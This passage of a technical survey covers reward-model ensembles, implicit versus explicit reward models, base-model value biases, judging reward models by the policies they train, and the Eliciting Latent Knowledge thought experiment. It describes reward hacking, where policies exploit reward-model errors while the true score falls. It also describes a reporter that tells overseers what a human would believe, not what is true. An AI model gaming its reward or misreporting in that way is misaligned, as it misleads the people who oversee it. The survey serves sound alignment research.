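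Ensembles helped more when the KL penalty, which keeps a policy close to the original, was weak. In one experiment with the smallest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues halved the penalty. The judge's average score for the policy fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with an ensemble from one pretraining seed, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with an ensemble from five seeds. All three declines are signs of reward hacking, but the last is much smaller. More cautious ways of combining scores, such as taking the lowest, rarely did much better than averaging them.

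Some errors survived averaging because all five models made them. Policies trained on the ensembles changed in ways that the preference data did not justify:

- About half of the assistant's answers became lists. In the preference data, only about 8% of answers were lists, and they were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, but nothing close to this.
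- When the reward was for agreeing with the source article, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that makes few claims has few chances to be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models extrapolate in the same way far from their training data. For summary length, the cause could be a weak preference in the data that every model extrapolated too far. The lists are harder to explain this way, and may have more to do with what the five models had in common before preference training, such as their design and the source of their training text.

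### What agreement between reward models can show

*RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the most common way to estimate how uncertain a reward model's scores are. The usual measure is the spread of the members' scores for an answer. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this spread measures. They treat each score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Suppose there are $J$ models, each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two models' errors is $\rho$. If the models' scores are on a common scale, then

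$$\text{variance of the average's error} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right), \qquad \text{expected spread} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho),$$

where the spread is the average squared distance between a member's score and the ensemble's average. For five models, and with $\sigma^2 = 1$, the formulas give:

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average's error | Expected spread |
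|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The models in the bottom row agree most closely, but averaging them hardly reduces the error. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average never falls below 0.5, so even a huge ensemble reduces variance no more than two independent models would.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Suppose all five models score lists two points higher than the same content in paragraphs. The scores would be the same whether lists really are two points better or all five models overrate them by two points. As with the planner and reward function in the previous section, two quantities can change together without changing anything observable. Here, though, developers can resolve the ambiguity with information from outside the ensemble. They can ask people to compare lists with paragraphs,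 or use a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

A stronger language model can also serve as an outside judge, but its errors complicate the comparison. If the judge rates an answer two points too low, all five models seem to overrate it by two points, which looks just like an error the models share. Afrin and Shihab propose using two judges whose errors are independent. Developers measure the models' apparent errors against each judge, then calculate the covariance between the two sets, so that errors only one judge makes cancel on average. This works best with two very different judges, such as a program that checks answers and a language model.

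An ensemble's spread is still useful as a warning. If the scores are on the same scale and two members disagree strongly about an answer, at least one is wrong, and a developer can ask people about that answer or avoid it. But results have been mixed. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found in 2022 that using disagreement to decide which answers people should compare next worked no better than choosing at random. They suspected that their models were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained model.

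World models have the same problem. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines an ensemble for predicting a robot's movements whose members share 89% of their weights. The members differ only in small final parts that take the same internal state as input, so the spread of their predictions cannot reflect an error in that state.

### Two ways to compute the score

Two reward models can start from the same base model, learn from the same comparisons with the same loss, and still differ in how they compute the score. An explicit reward model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers $\mathbf{h}(x,y)$, called the hidden representation, and takes a weighted sum of them. An implicit reward model uses the probabilities that a language model gives to answers:

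$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h}(x,y), \qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is a list of learned weights, $\beta$ is a fixed positive number, $\pi$ is the language model after training on the comparisons, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the same model before training. An answer has a high implicit score if training made it much more probable. Direct preference optimisation, a popular way of training language models on preferences, produces a model that can both write answers and score them in this way.

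*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that this difference changes what the model learns. The paper proves this for a simplified case in which every answer is a single token (a word or part of a word) and training leaves the hidden representations fixed. In the implicit model, each comparison then changes only the output weights of the two tokens in it. If two tokens never appear in training, their output weights don't change, so the model gives them equal scores and its accuracy on them is 50%. An explicit model uses the same weights $\mathbf{u}$ for every token, so it can rank new tokens correctly if their hidden representations resemble those of the tokens people preferred.

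In a simple experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agree with a statement to answers that disagree. Both kinds were perfect on the original answers. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far below chance. Raising the probability of one way of agreeing had apparently lowered the probability of other ways.

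Larger experiments used six base models, three seeds and two training sets, one of comparisons between chat answers and the other of comparisons between maths solutions.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
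| Maths | Held-out maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another data set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit and implicit models trained on maths scored almost the same on held-out data. On maths from another data set, the explicit models did even better than on the held-out data, while the implicit ones were close to guessing. Among the models trained on chat, the explicit ones had the better held-out score, but a developer who chose them for that reason would have lost about 10 points on maths and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain why the implicit models did better on those tasks. The more suitable inductive bias therefore depends on the kind of shift a developer expects.

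Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit models are weaker because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise routes that visit every point of a network exactly once and return to the start. The implicit models picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs but never generated a correct one, so recognising good answers did not require being able to produce them.

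Explicit models are also sensitive to wording. Their accuracy on chat answers fell by almost 9 points after paraphrasing or translation. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes rewordings that keep an answer's meaning but reverse which of two answers a reward model scores higher.

### Asking people for their reasons

A person who compares two options can also say why one is better, which may rule out some of the false cues. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example like the coloured shapes. Someone wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough for toys, and in every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue. Size and colour explain the preferences equally well, but the statement "because the box is larger" identifies size as the feature that matters.

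Their method represents the robot's movements in each attempt as a list of numbers $\boldsymbol{\phi}$. A language model with fixed weights turns the task description into a list $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ and the stated reason into a list $\boldsymbol{\psi}$. The reward is $\boldsymbol{\phi}\cdot\boldsymbol{\theta}$, and the method splits $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ into a part along the reason and a remainder:

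$$\boldsymbol{\phi}_{\parallel} = \frac{\boldsymbol{\phi}\cdot\boldsymbol{\psi}}{|\boldsymbol{\psi}|^2}\,\boldsymbol{\psi}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\phi}_{\perp} = \boldsymbol{\phi} - \boldsymbol{\phi}_{\parallel}.$$

During training, the reward from the first part alone has to predict the preference by the Bradley–Terry formula. A penalty pushes the reward from the remainder to be equal for the two attempts, so that features unrelated to the reason cannot explain the choice.

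Hwang and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up and always blue when the task was to place it. The table shows accuracy on the picking task.

| Training method | Held-out comparisons | Colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only, picking task | 98.0% | 54.0% |
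| Preferences only, both tasks | 95.3% | 60.0% |
| Both tasks, reasons as an extra training signal | 94.0% | 62.0% |
| Both tasks, reasons with the split | 99.3% | 82.0% |

The differences on held-out comparisons were small, but the split raised accuracy by at least 20 points when the colours were swapped. It still raised accuracy to 78.3% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, which helps because people take longer to give a reason than to make a choice. However, with four tasks, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training on one of them, and a looser version of the penalty reached only 63.3% in the test above.

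A reason in words also does not specify what "larger" looks like. If the large cube were red in every task, the network could represent redness along the direction for "the cube is larger" and still satisfy every part of the training objective. The method probably works here partly because the same reason appears in two tasks with opposite colours. Hwang and colleagues generated the preferences and reasons by computer, and acknowledge that real people's reasons may be unreliable. For example, someone who prefers an answer for its confident tone may sincerely say it is more accurate.

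### The base model as an inductive bias

The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues compared all started from the same design and the same source of text, so they differed only by chance. Developers more often choose between base models from different companies, which differ systematically. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. It compared how highly each model scored different words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

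The comparison used a word list that psychologists had developed to distinguish agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "freedom"), from communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family"). Models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than models built on Gemma did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, so the models were not just scoring the same words highly whatever the question. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3, compared with five and none for Gemma-based models.

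These ten models had different developers and training data, which could have caused the gap. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model of similar size, using identical preference data and training settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. More data narrowed it, but a substantial reduction took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

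Even that may not be enough for other base models or training methods. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and training on about 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap. The gap was also large between public Llama and Gemma reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a regulariser that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

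Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the base models. Before any training on the preference data, Llama already gave agency words relatively higher probabilities as answers to the positive questions, and Gemma did the same for communion words. The pattern appeared in versions trained only to predict text, so it does not depend on later training as a chat assistant. Across chat versions of many sizes, Llama leaned more towards "freedom" and Gemma more towards "love" in all 21 pairs. Larger models generally showed a larger difference.

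The evidence comes mainly from one-word answers to broad questions, whereas a policy trained on these reward models would mostly write longer answers to narrower questions. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of a few words, but those are still very different from ordinary conversation. It would be useful to know how often the difference changes which of two realistic answers scores higher.

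Still, the experiment with identical data shows that choosing a base model means choosing an inductive bias. The human comparisons don't determine how to rank many of the answers they don't cover, and what the base model learned from its pretraining text helps determine those rankings. Developers often choose a base model for its accuracy, size or price, but their choice also affects how the reward model tends to rank freedom and love.

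An ensemble of reward models built on Llama would probably share Llama's preference for agency, so their agreement would not reveal it. Adding models built on Gemma and Qwen would expose the disagreement, which is a good reason to mix base models, but the average would then depend on how many models of each family the developer happened to include. A better test could not settle the disagreement, because it is not about facts. The developer would have to ask the people the system is meant to serve, and they may disagree with one another.

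## Choosing a reward model by the policy it trains

Developers who have several equally accurate reward models, whether from different random seeds or different base models, could train a policy on each and keep the reward model that produced the best policy. This tests each reward model on the answers it scores highest, which an ordinary test set rarely contains. If a reward model wrongly gives a top score to one answer in 1,000, best-of-1,000 sampling will select such an answer about 63% of the time, as calculated earlier. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to score apologies highly. A policy trained on it can raise its score simply by producing more apologies.

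### Small test error, large regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Lukas Fluri and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small test error guarantees low regret. They also prove that, for any fixed test error, regret can be high under some realistic data distributions. The second result requires a bad policy whose actions are rare in the data.

A simplified case with one prompt shows how both can be true. Let $D(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ in the data, $r^*$ the true reward and $r$ the learned one, and suppose the average error is

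$$\sum_y D(y)\,|r(y) - r^*(y)| = \varepsilon.$$

No term in the sum can exceed $\varepsilon$, so the error on answer $y$ is at most $\varepsilon / D(y)$. When $\varepsilon = 0.001$, true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every possible answer makes up at least 1% of the data, no error exceeds 0.1, and a policy that always gives the top-scoring answer falls at most 0.2 short of the best possible reward. But if a worthless answer makes up only 0.1% of the data, the reward model can overrate it by a full point, and the policy may always give that answer. A language model can produce so many different answers that almost all of them are far rarer than 0.1%, so the guarantee would require an unrealistically small test error.

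### What a KL penalty changes

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that the usual KL penalty discourages the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. With the penalty, training maximises the average reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the policy that does this best is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

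Suppose the starting policy gives a worthless answer one time in a million, and the reward model scores that answer one point above all others, which score equally. With $\tau = 0.1$, the best policy by this measure gives the worthless answer about 2% of the time. With $\tau = 0.05$, it does so more than 99% of the time. The penalty suppresses an equally rare excellent answer just as much, so a strong penalty also limits real improvement. Fluri and colleagues show that high regret remains possible with this kind of regularisation.

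Best-of-$n$ sampling optimizes less strongly because it can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely. Even best-of-1,000 would select a one-in-a-million answer at most 0.1% of the time.

The size of the largest errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports that a KL penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. Suppose one answer in 100 million has a score of 10,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by 100 at a KL divergence of only about 0.13. If scores instead followed a light-tailed distribution, such as an exponential with a mean of 1, an answer that rare would score about 18, and the same change would raise the average by less than 0.2.

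Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of the reward models they measured were consistent with a light-tailed distribution. Their theory implies that when errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty allows more true reward. This may not hold in practice, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that halving the penalty lowered their judge's score for policies trained on single reward models and on ensembles.

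### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Human judgments of the trained policies would be ideal, but they are expensive and too slow to collect during training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies therefore used a model in place of people. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) traces this method to Leo Gao and colleagues. A "gold" reward model labels the comparisons, other reward models learn from its labels, and the gold model then scores the policies trained against them. The gold score typically rises at first and then often falls, while the learned model's score keeps rising.

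Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used this method to test how well accuracy predicts the quality of the policy. They trained ten reward models from Meta's Llama 3 8B, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model in turn served as the true reward while the other nine were candidates, which gave 90 pairs. They measured the fraction of the possible gain that each candidate achieved:

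$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimised for the candidate, and $\pi^*$ the policy optimised for the true reward with the same settings. The rank correlation between accuracy and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for training policies, run without a KL penalty. The policy optimised for the most accurate candidate had an average reciprocal rank of 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. This average would be 1 if that policy were always best and 0.5 if it were always second.

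These correlations cover reward models with quite different amounts of label noise. Among candidates of similar accuracy, the policies could still differ considerably. This would not happen if every score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. With standard deviations $\sigma_r$ for the true reward and $\sigma_z$ for the noise,

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arctan(\sigma_z/\sigma_r)}{180^\circ}, \qquad \text{real share of a gain in score} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_z^2}.$$

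If the two standard deviations are equal, accuracy is 75% and half of any gain in score is real. If the errors were random noise, any two reward models with 75% accuracy would be equally useful. But Wen and colleagues found that, even at similar accuracies, the true score hardly fell with one choice of true reward as they selected from more answers, while with another it fell for nearly every candidate reward model. The errors must have been more systematic than random noise.

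Accuracy can predict the outcome better when the test comparisons suit the optimization method. For PPO, it predicted best on comparisons between very good and middling answers, and for best-of-n, on comparisons between middling and poor ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so a reward model's ranking of the best answers matters more. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlations only slightly, from about 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and to 0.67 for PPO.

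The true reward in this experiment was a reward model built on the same base model as the candidates and trained on mostly the same labels. Human preferences probably differ from a reward model in ways that these ten models do not differ from one another, so accuracy may be a worse guide in practice than the correlations suggest.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can also produce a poor policy without making any ranking errors. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this with reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model scores the answers that a policy is likely to give:

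$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two answers drawn independently from the policy. PPO and related algorithms are policy-gradient methods, which make an answer more probable if it scores above the policy's current average and less probable if it scores below. If all likely answers have nearly the same score, the policy hardly changes.

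Suppose three equally likely answers have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. It ranks them correctly, but the differences are 50 times too small, so the reward variance is 2,500 times too small and the policy at first learns 50 times more slowly. Multiplying all scores by 50 would fix this example. Developers often rescale scores to a standard range, but this doesn't help if most of that range separates answers the policy almost never gives, such as gibberish.

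Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power −1/3. In their main experiment, the true reward was again a model. They trained five reward models, each on a different mix of comparisons between answers from the starting policy and comparisons between answers from an existing data set. They also made a compressed version of the true reward, which shrank the differences between scores but kept the scores in the same order. The table shows three of the five learned models, the compressed true reward and the original true reward.

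| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the data set's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's answers only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned from both in equal parts | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Learned from the data set's answers only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

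The compressed reward ranked every pair correctly but improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, a learned reward model improved the policy faster than the true reward did. This advantage disappeared with longer training, because the true reward of policies trained with learned models levelled off earlier and could fall.

After one pass, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both kinds of answer. Combining variance and accuracy gave a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, including one that the researchers deliberately made accurate and slow. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy is not always negatively correlated with improvement.

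Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model can change with the starting policy. Suppose A and B are both excellent answers, but one reward model scores only A highly and another scores only B highly. A policy that sometimes gives A and almost never gives B will learn quickly from the first model and very slowly from the second, and the reverse is true for a policy that sometimes gives B and almost never gives A. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models on four public reward models, the reward model that produced the largest true improvement varied with the language model. Another of the four had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training on it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

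These differences in speed do not affect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it, however close its scores are.

### Errors that do no harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some ranking errors speed up learning. Their example has one excellent answer with a true reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8, and several bad ones with −1. If the starting policy gives the mediocre answer much more often than the excellent one, it first learns to give mostly the mediocre answer and then nearly stops improving, because it rarely gives anything better. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1, the policy moved directly to the excellent one. A developer who compared the policies after limited training would therefore prefer the reward model with the error.

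Other errors hardly matter. For example, a poor answer that scores below the policy's average usually becomes less common whatever its exact score. Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on sufficiently improbable answers have almost no effect on policy-gradient training. Their result covers only a limited training time $T$, so it doesn't contradict Fluri and colleagues. It requires the probability of the wrongly scored answers to stay below a limit that shrinks in proportion to $e^{-10B^2T}$, where $B$ is the largest length of the vectors that represent the answers. With $B = 1$, each additional unit of time makes this limit about 22,000 times smaller. A reward model that is harmless in a short training run could therefore cause high regret in a longer one.

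### What benchmarks predict

Training a policy for every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers would rather use a benchmark to predict how well each policy would perform. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists reward-model benchmarks for chat, mathematics, long documents, images and individual users' preferences.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made one of the most thorough comparisons of reward models' benchmark scores with policy performance. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three bad ones. They tested 113 reward models on it, then used each to choose the best of 16 answers on seven other sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on these tasks. A program can check the answers to most of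 the tasks, so this result depends much less on using a model as the true reward. But the 113 models varied widely in quality, and such a correlation is weak evidence of which of two nearly equal models is better.

The benchmark was much less useful for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on example answers. Reward models built on the same Tulu line and trained on similar prompts produced similarly good policies, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Reward models built on Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 had some of the highest benchmark scores but often failed to improve the policy. Both lines start from the same base model, so a difference in later training alone can matter. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their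 own model rather than use that reward model itself.

Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. They then stopped counting a ranking error when every rejected answer scored below the policy's average, because such errors rarely do harm. This usually raised the correlation, but never to 0.4.

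Results for narrower uses also vary, as the table shows. *PRMB* (2026) tests reward models on counselling conversations, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether they follow individual users' preferences.

| Source | Predictor | Correlation for best-of-n | Correlation for PPO or similar training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 score | 0.87 | Levels off, depends on lineage |
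| Shang and colleagues | Accuracy | Not tested | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| *PRMB* | Its own score | 0.70 | Not reported |
| *PRMB* | RewardBench 2 score | 0.63 | Not reported |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Its own ranking | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The last three rows are weak evidence. The reported values imply about nine reward models for *PRMB* and six for *Personalized RewardBench*, too few to distinguish 0.70 from 0.63 or 0.26 from zero.

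A reward model that does well in best-of-n is not guaranteed to train a good policy either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports on three reward models that performed about equally well in best-of-n. When used to train policies with PPO, two of the three soon led to reward hacking.

### A near tie and a collapse

Some reward models write out their reasons before choosing between two answers, so developers can check the reasons as well as the choice. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used each of two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train the same policy. The models' accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. With Qwen3-14B, the policy kept improving on tests of mathematics, science, programming and conversation, but with RRM-32B, its performance on these tests collapsed even though its reward kept rising.

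Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to correct verdicts reached for bad reasons. For example, when someone is upset about a failed presentation, a reward model might correctly prefer a sympathetic answer, but only because that answer contains a bulleted list. Depending on the benchmark, 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that missed the main point, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the two models' reasons matched them.

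Across the reward models Lai and colleagues used for training, ordinary accuracy correlated with the policy's final performance at only 0.22 to 0.38. A stricter score, which counts a verdict as correct only if the reason is also right, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. But the collapsed policy accounts for much of this difference. For the six other reward models whose full results they list, the correlations work out to about 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Lai and colleagues had also trained two of those six to give matching reasons. Checking reasons is still promising because it distinguished two reward models that accuracy could not, but it needs testing on more reward models from other developers. A written reason may also differ from what produced the verdict.

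### Whether the best policy identifies the best reward model

Comparing reward models by the policies they train measures what developers care about, and it would have revealed RRM-32B's weakness when three accuracy benchmarks did not. The trained policy's performance is good evidence for choosing a reward model for a particular starting policy, training algorithm and training length, but weaker evidence that the reward model correctly judges which answers are better. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) makes the same point about robots, whose performance also depends on how they explore, the design of the policy and how researchers reset the environment between attempts.

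The most important choice is how long to train the policies before comparing them. An early comparison favours reward models that improve the policy quickly, including some whose errors make it worse later. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, which is sensible for finding a good policy but can hide any later decline. A developer who plans to train for longer, or to reuse the reward model on a stronger policy, needs to see that decline.

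Comparing policies at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, rather than after the same number of steps, makes training speed matter less. Razin and colleagues found that more accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence, even when they took longer. Developers can also continue some runs beyond the planned length to see whether the judge's score starts to fall while the reward model's score keeps rising. Both checks require evaluating each policy many times instead of once.

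The method also needs a reliable judge. A program can check many answers in mathematics and programming, but the judge for advice or conversation is usually another language model. Selecting for that model's ratings can favour a reward model that makes the same mistakes. If developers try many reward models and keep the one whose policy the judge rates highest, part of its lead will come from luck or the judge's errors. Testing with a second judge and new prompts can reveal some of this overestimate. Even then, two reward models may produce policies that receive equal ratings but behave differently on prompts outside the tests.

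## Reporting what is true or what a human would believe

People can rate a policy only on results they can observe, and a result can look good without being good. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents a thought experiment about this problem, in which two models give the same answers whenever people can check them but can give different answers when people can't.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras, sensors and machinery. It has a world model, called the predictor, that takes the video so far and a planned sequence of actions and predicts the video that will follow. The system searches through many plans and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate highest. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake. People who watched the predicted video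 would approve, but the predictor could hardly get that video right without representing the swap somewhere in its activations.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second model that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers can train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, but they also need it to answer correctly when people can't be sure.

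### Two reporters

Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each represent the world with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's variables might describe what is at each point in space. The human's might include the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag".

One possible reporter, the direct translator, computes the human's variables from the predictor's. For example, it searches the points in space for the diamond. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would conclude.

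| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond in the room? | Human simulator: is the diamond in the room? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | no | no |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | no | yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first two. One labelled red circle would have eliminated two of the four rules in the coloured-shapes example, but adding an example of the third kind would not help here, because people would label it wrongly.

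Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. If people mislabel one checkable case in 10,000, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores 100%, while the direct translator scores 99.99%. A large enough held-out test would then favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, partly because developers could penalise only answers that people are confident are wrong.

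Better-informed labellers help up to a point. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. Someone who tampers with the camera through weakness 9 knows what happened, while an observer may think only of weaknesses 12, 17 and 90 and conclude that nothing is wrong. Labels from the person who tampered would count against a reporter that simulates this observer, but not against one that simulates a very careful observer who checks all 100. The second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. Christiano and colleagues extend the argument to people with AI assistants. The reporter could then simulate the best-informed human available, and would fail wherever the predictor understands something that human does not.

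### Why a complexity penalty can favour either reporter

If both reporters fit the labels perfectly, training with a regulariser will return the one with the smaller penalty. Penalising complexity seems promising because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, whereas the direct translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But the size of that mapping depends on how different the two sets of concepts are.

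Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid, and they think in terms of a few kinds of object that move, flicker or stay still. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, while the human simulator only has to store how the objects behave. A description of behavior such as "moves diagonally at speed 1" is the same length whether the object has 5 cells or 5,000.

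Suppose people have $m$ concepts, each corresponds to an irregular pattern in a square of $a \times a$ cells, and each cell takes one bit to specify. If the human model takes $H$ bits, then roughly

$$\text{length of direct translator} = m a^2, \qquad \text{length of human simulator} = H.$$

With $m = 100$ and $H = 50{,}000$, the result depends on the size of the patterns:

| Side of each pattern | Direct translator | Human simulator | Shorter reporter |
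|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cells | 10,000 bits | 50,000 bits | Direct translator |
| 22 cells | 48,400 bits | 50,000 bits | Direct translator, barely |
| 30 cells | 90,000 bits | 50,000 bits | Human simulator |

Developers could train a separate reporter for each question. A direct translator for one object needs only $a^2$ bits, while the simulator may still need most of the human model, so the crossover moves from about 22 cells to about 224. Training separate reporters makes the penalty useful over a wider range but does not remove the limit.

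Two other considerations shift the crossover. The predictor may already contain a good model of people, since it has to predict what they will do on camera. If the reporter can reuse that model, the human simulator becomes much shorter. But a human with powerful AI assistants takes longer to describe than a human alone, which lengthens the simulator, though nobody has shown that it does so by enough.

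A complexity penalty is therefore most likely to work when the predictor represents the world in roughly human terms, which is also when people have the best chance of understanding its predictions without a reporter. Which solution is simpler depends partly on what a network already represents, as with the simplicity measures for trained networks.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which devised the thought experiment, offered prizes for new ideas. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. Winning proposals overcame the counterexamples already published, but new counterexamples followed. One proposal was to start with a simple predictor, for which the direct translator is shorter, and then make the predictor gradually more powerful while penalising only changes to the reporter. This resembles a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system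 trained to be honest early on will stay honest because that takes only small updates. The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, quite different way of representing the world, such as tracking cells as well as objects. The direct translator then has to translate the whole new representation at once, and adding a human simulator for the new part may be simpler.

### Penalising computation

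A penalty on computation time might work better, because the predictor has already computed much of what the direct translator needs. To find out whether someone tampered with the camera, the human simulator may have to check 100 possible weaknesses, while the direct translator can read off the one the predictor has identified.

The counterexample is again a very large predictor. Suppose it has $10^{13}$ variables and the direct translator must read one in 1,000 of them to answer a question, which takes $10^{10}$ steps. If simulating the human takes $10^9$ steps, the simulator is ten times as fast.

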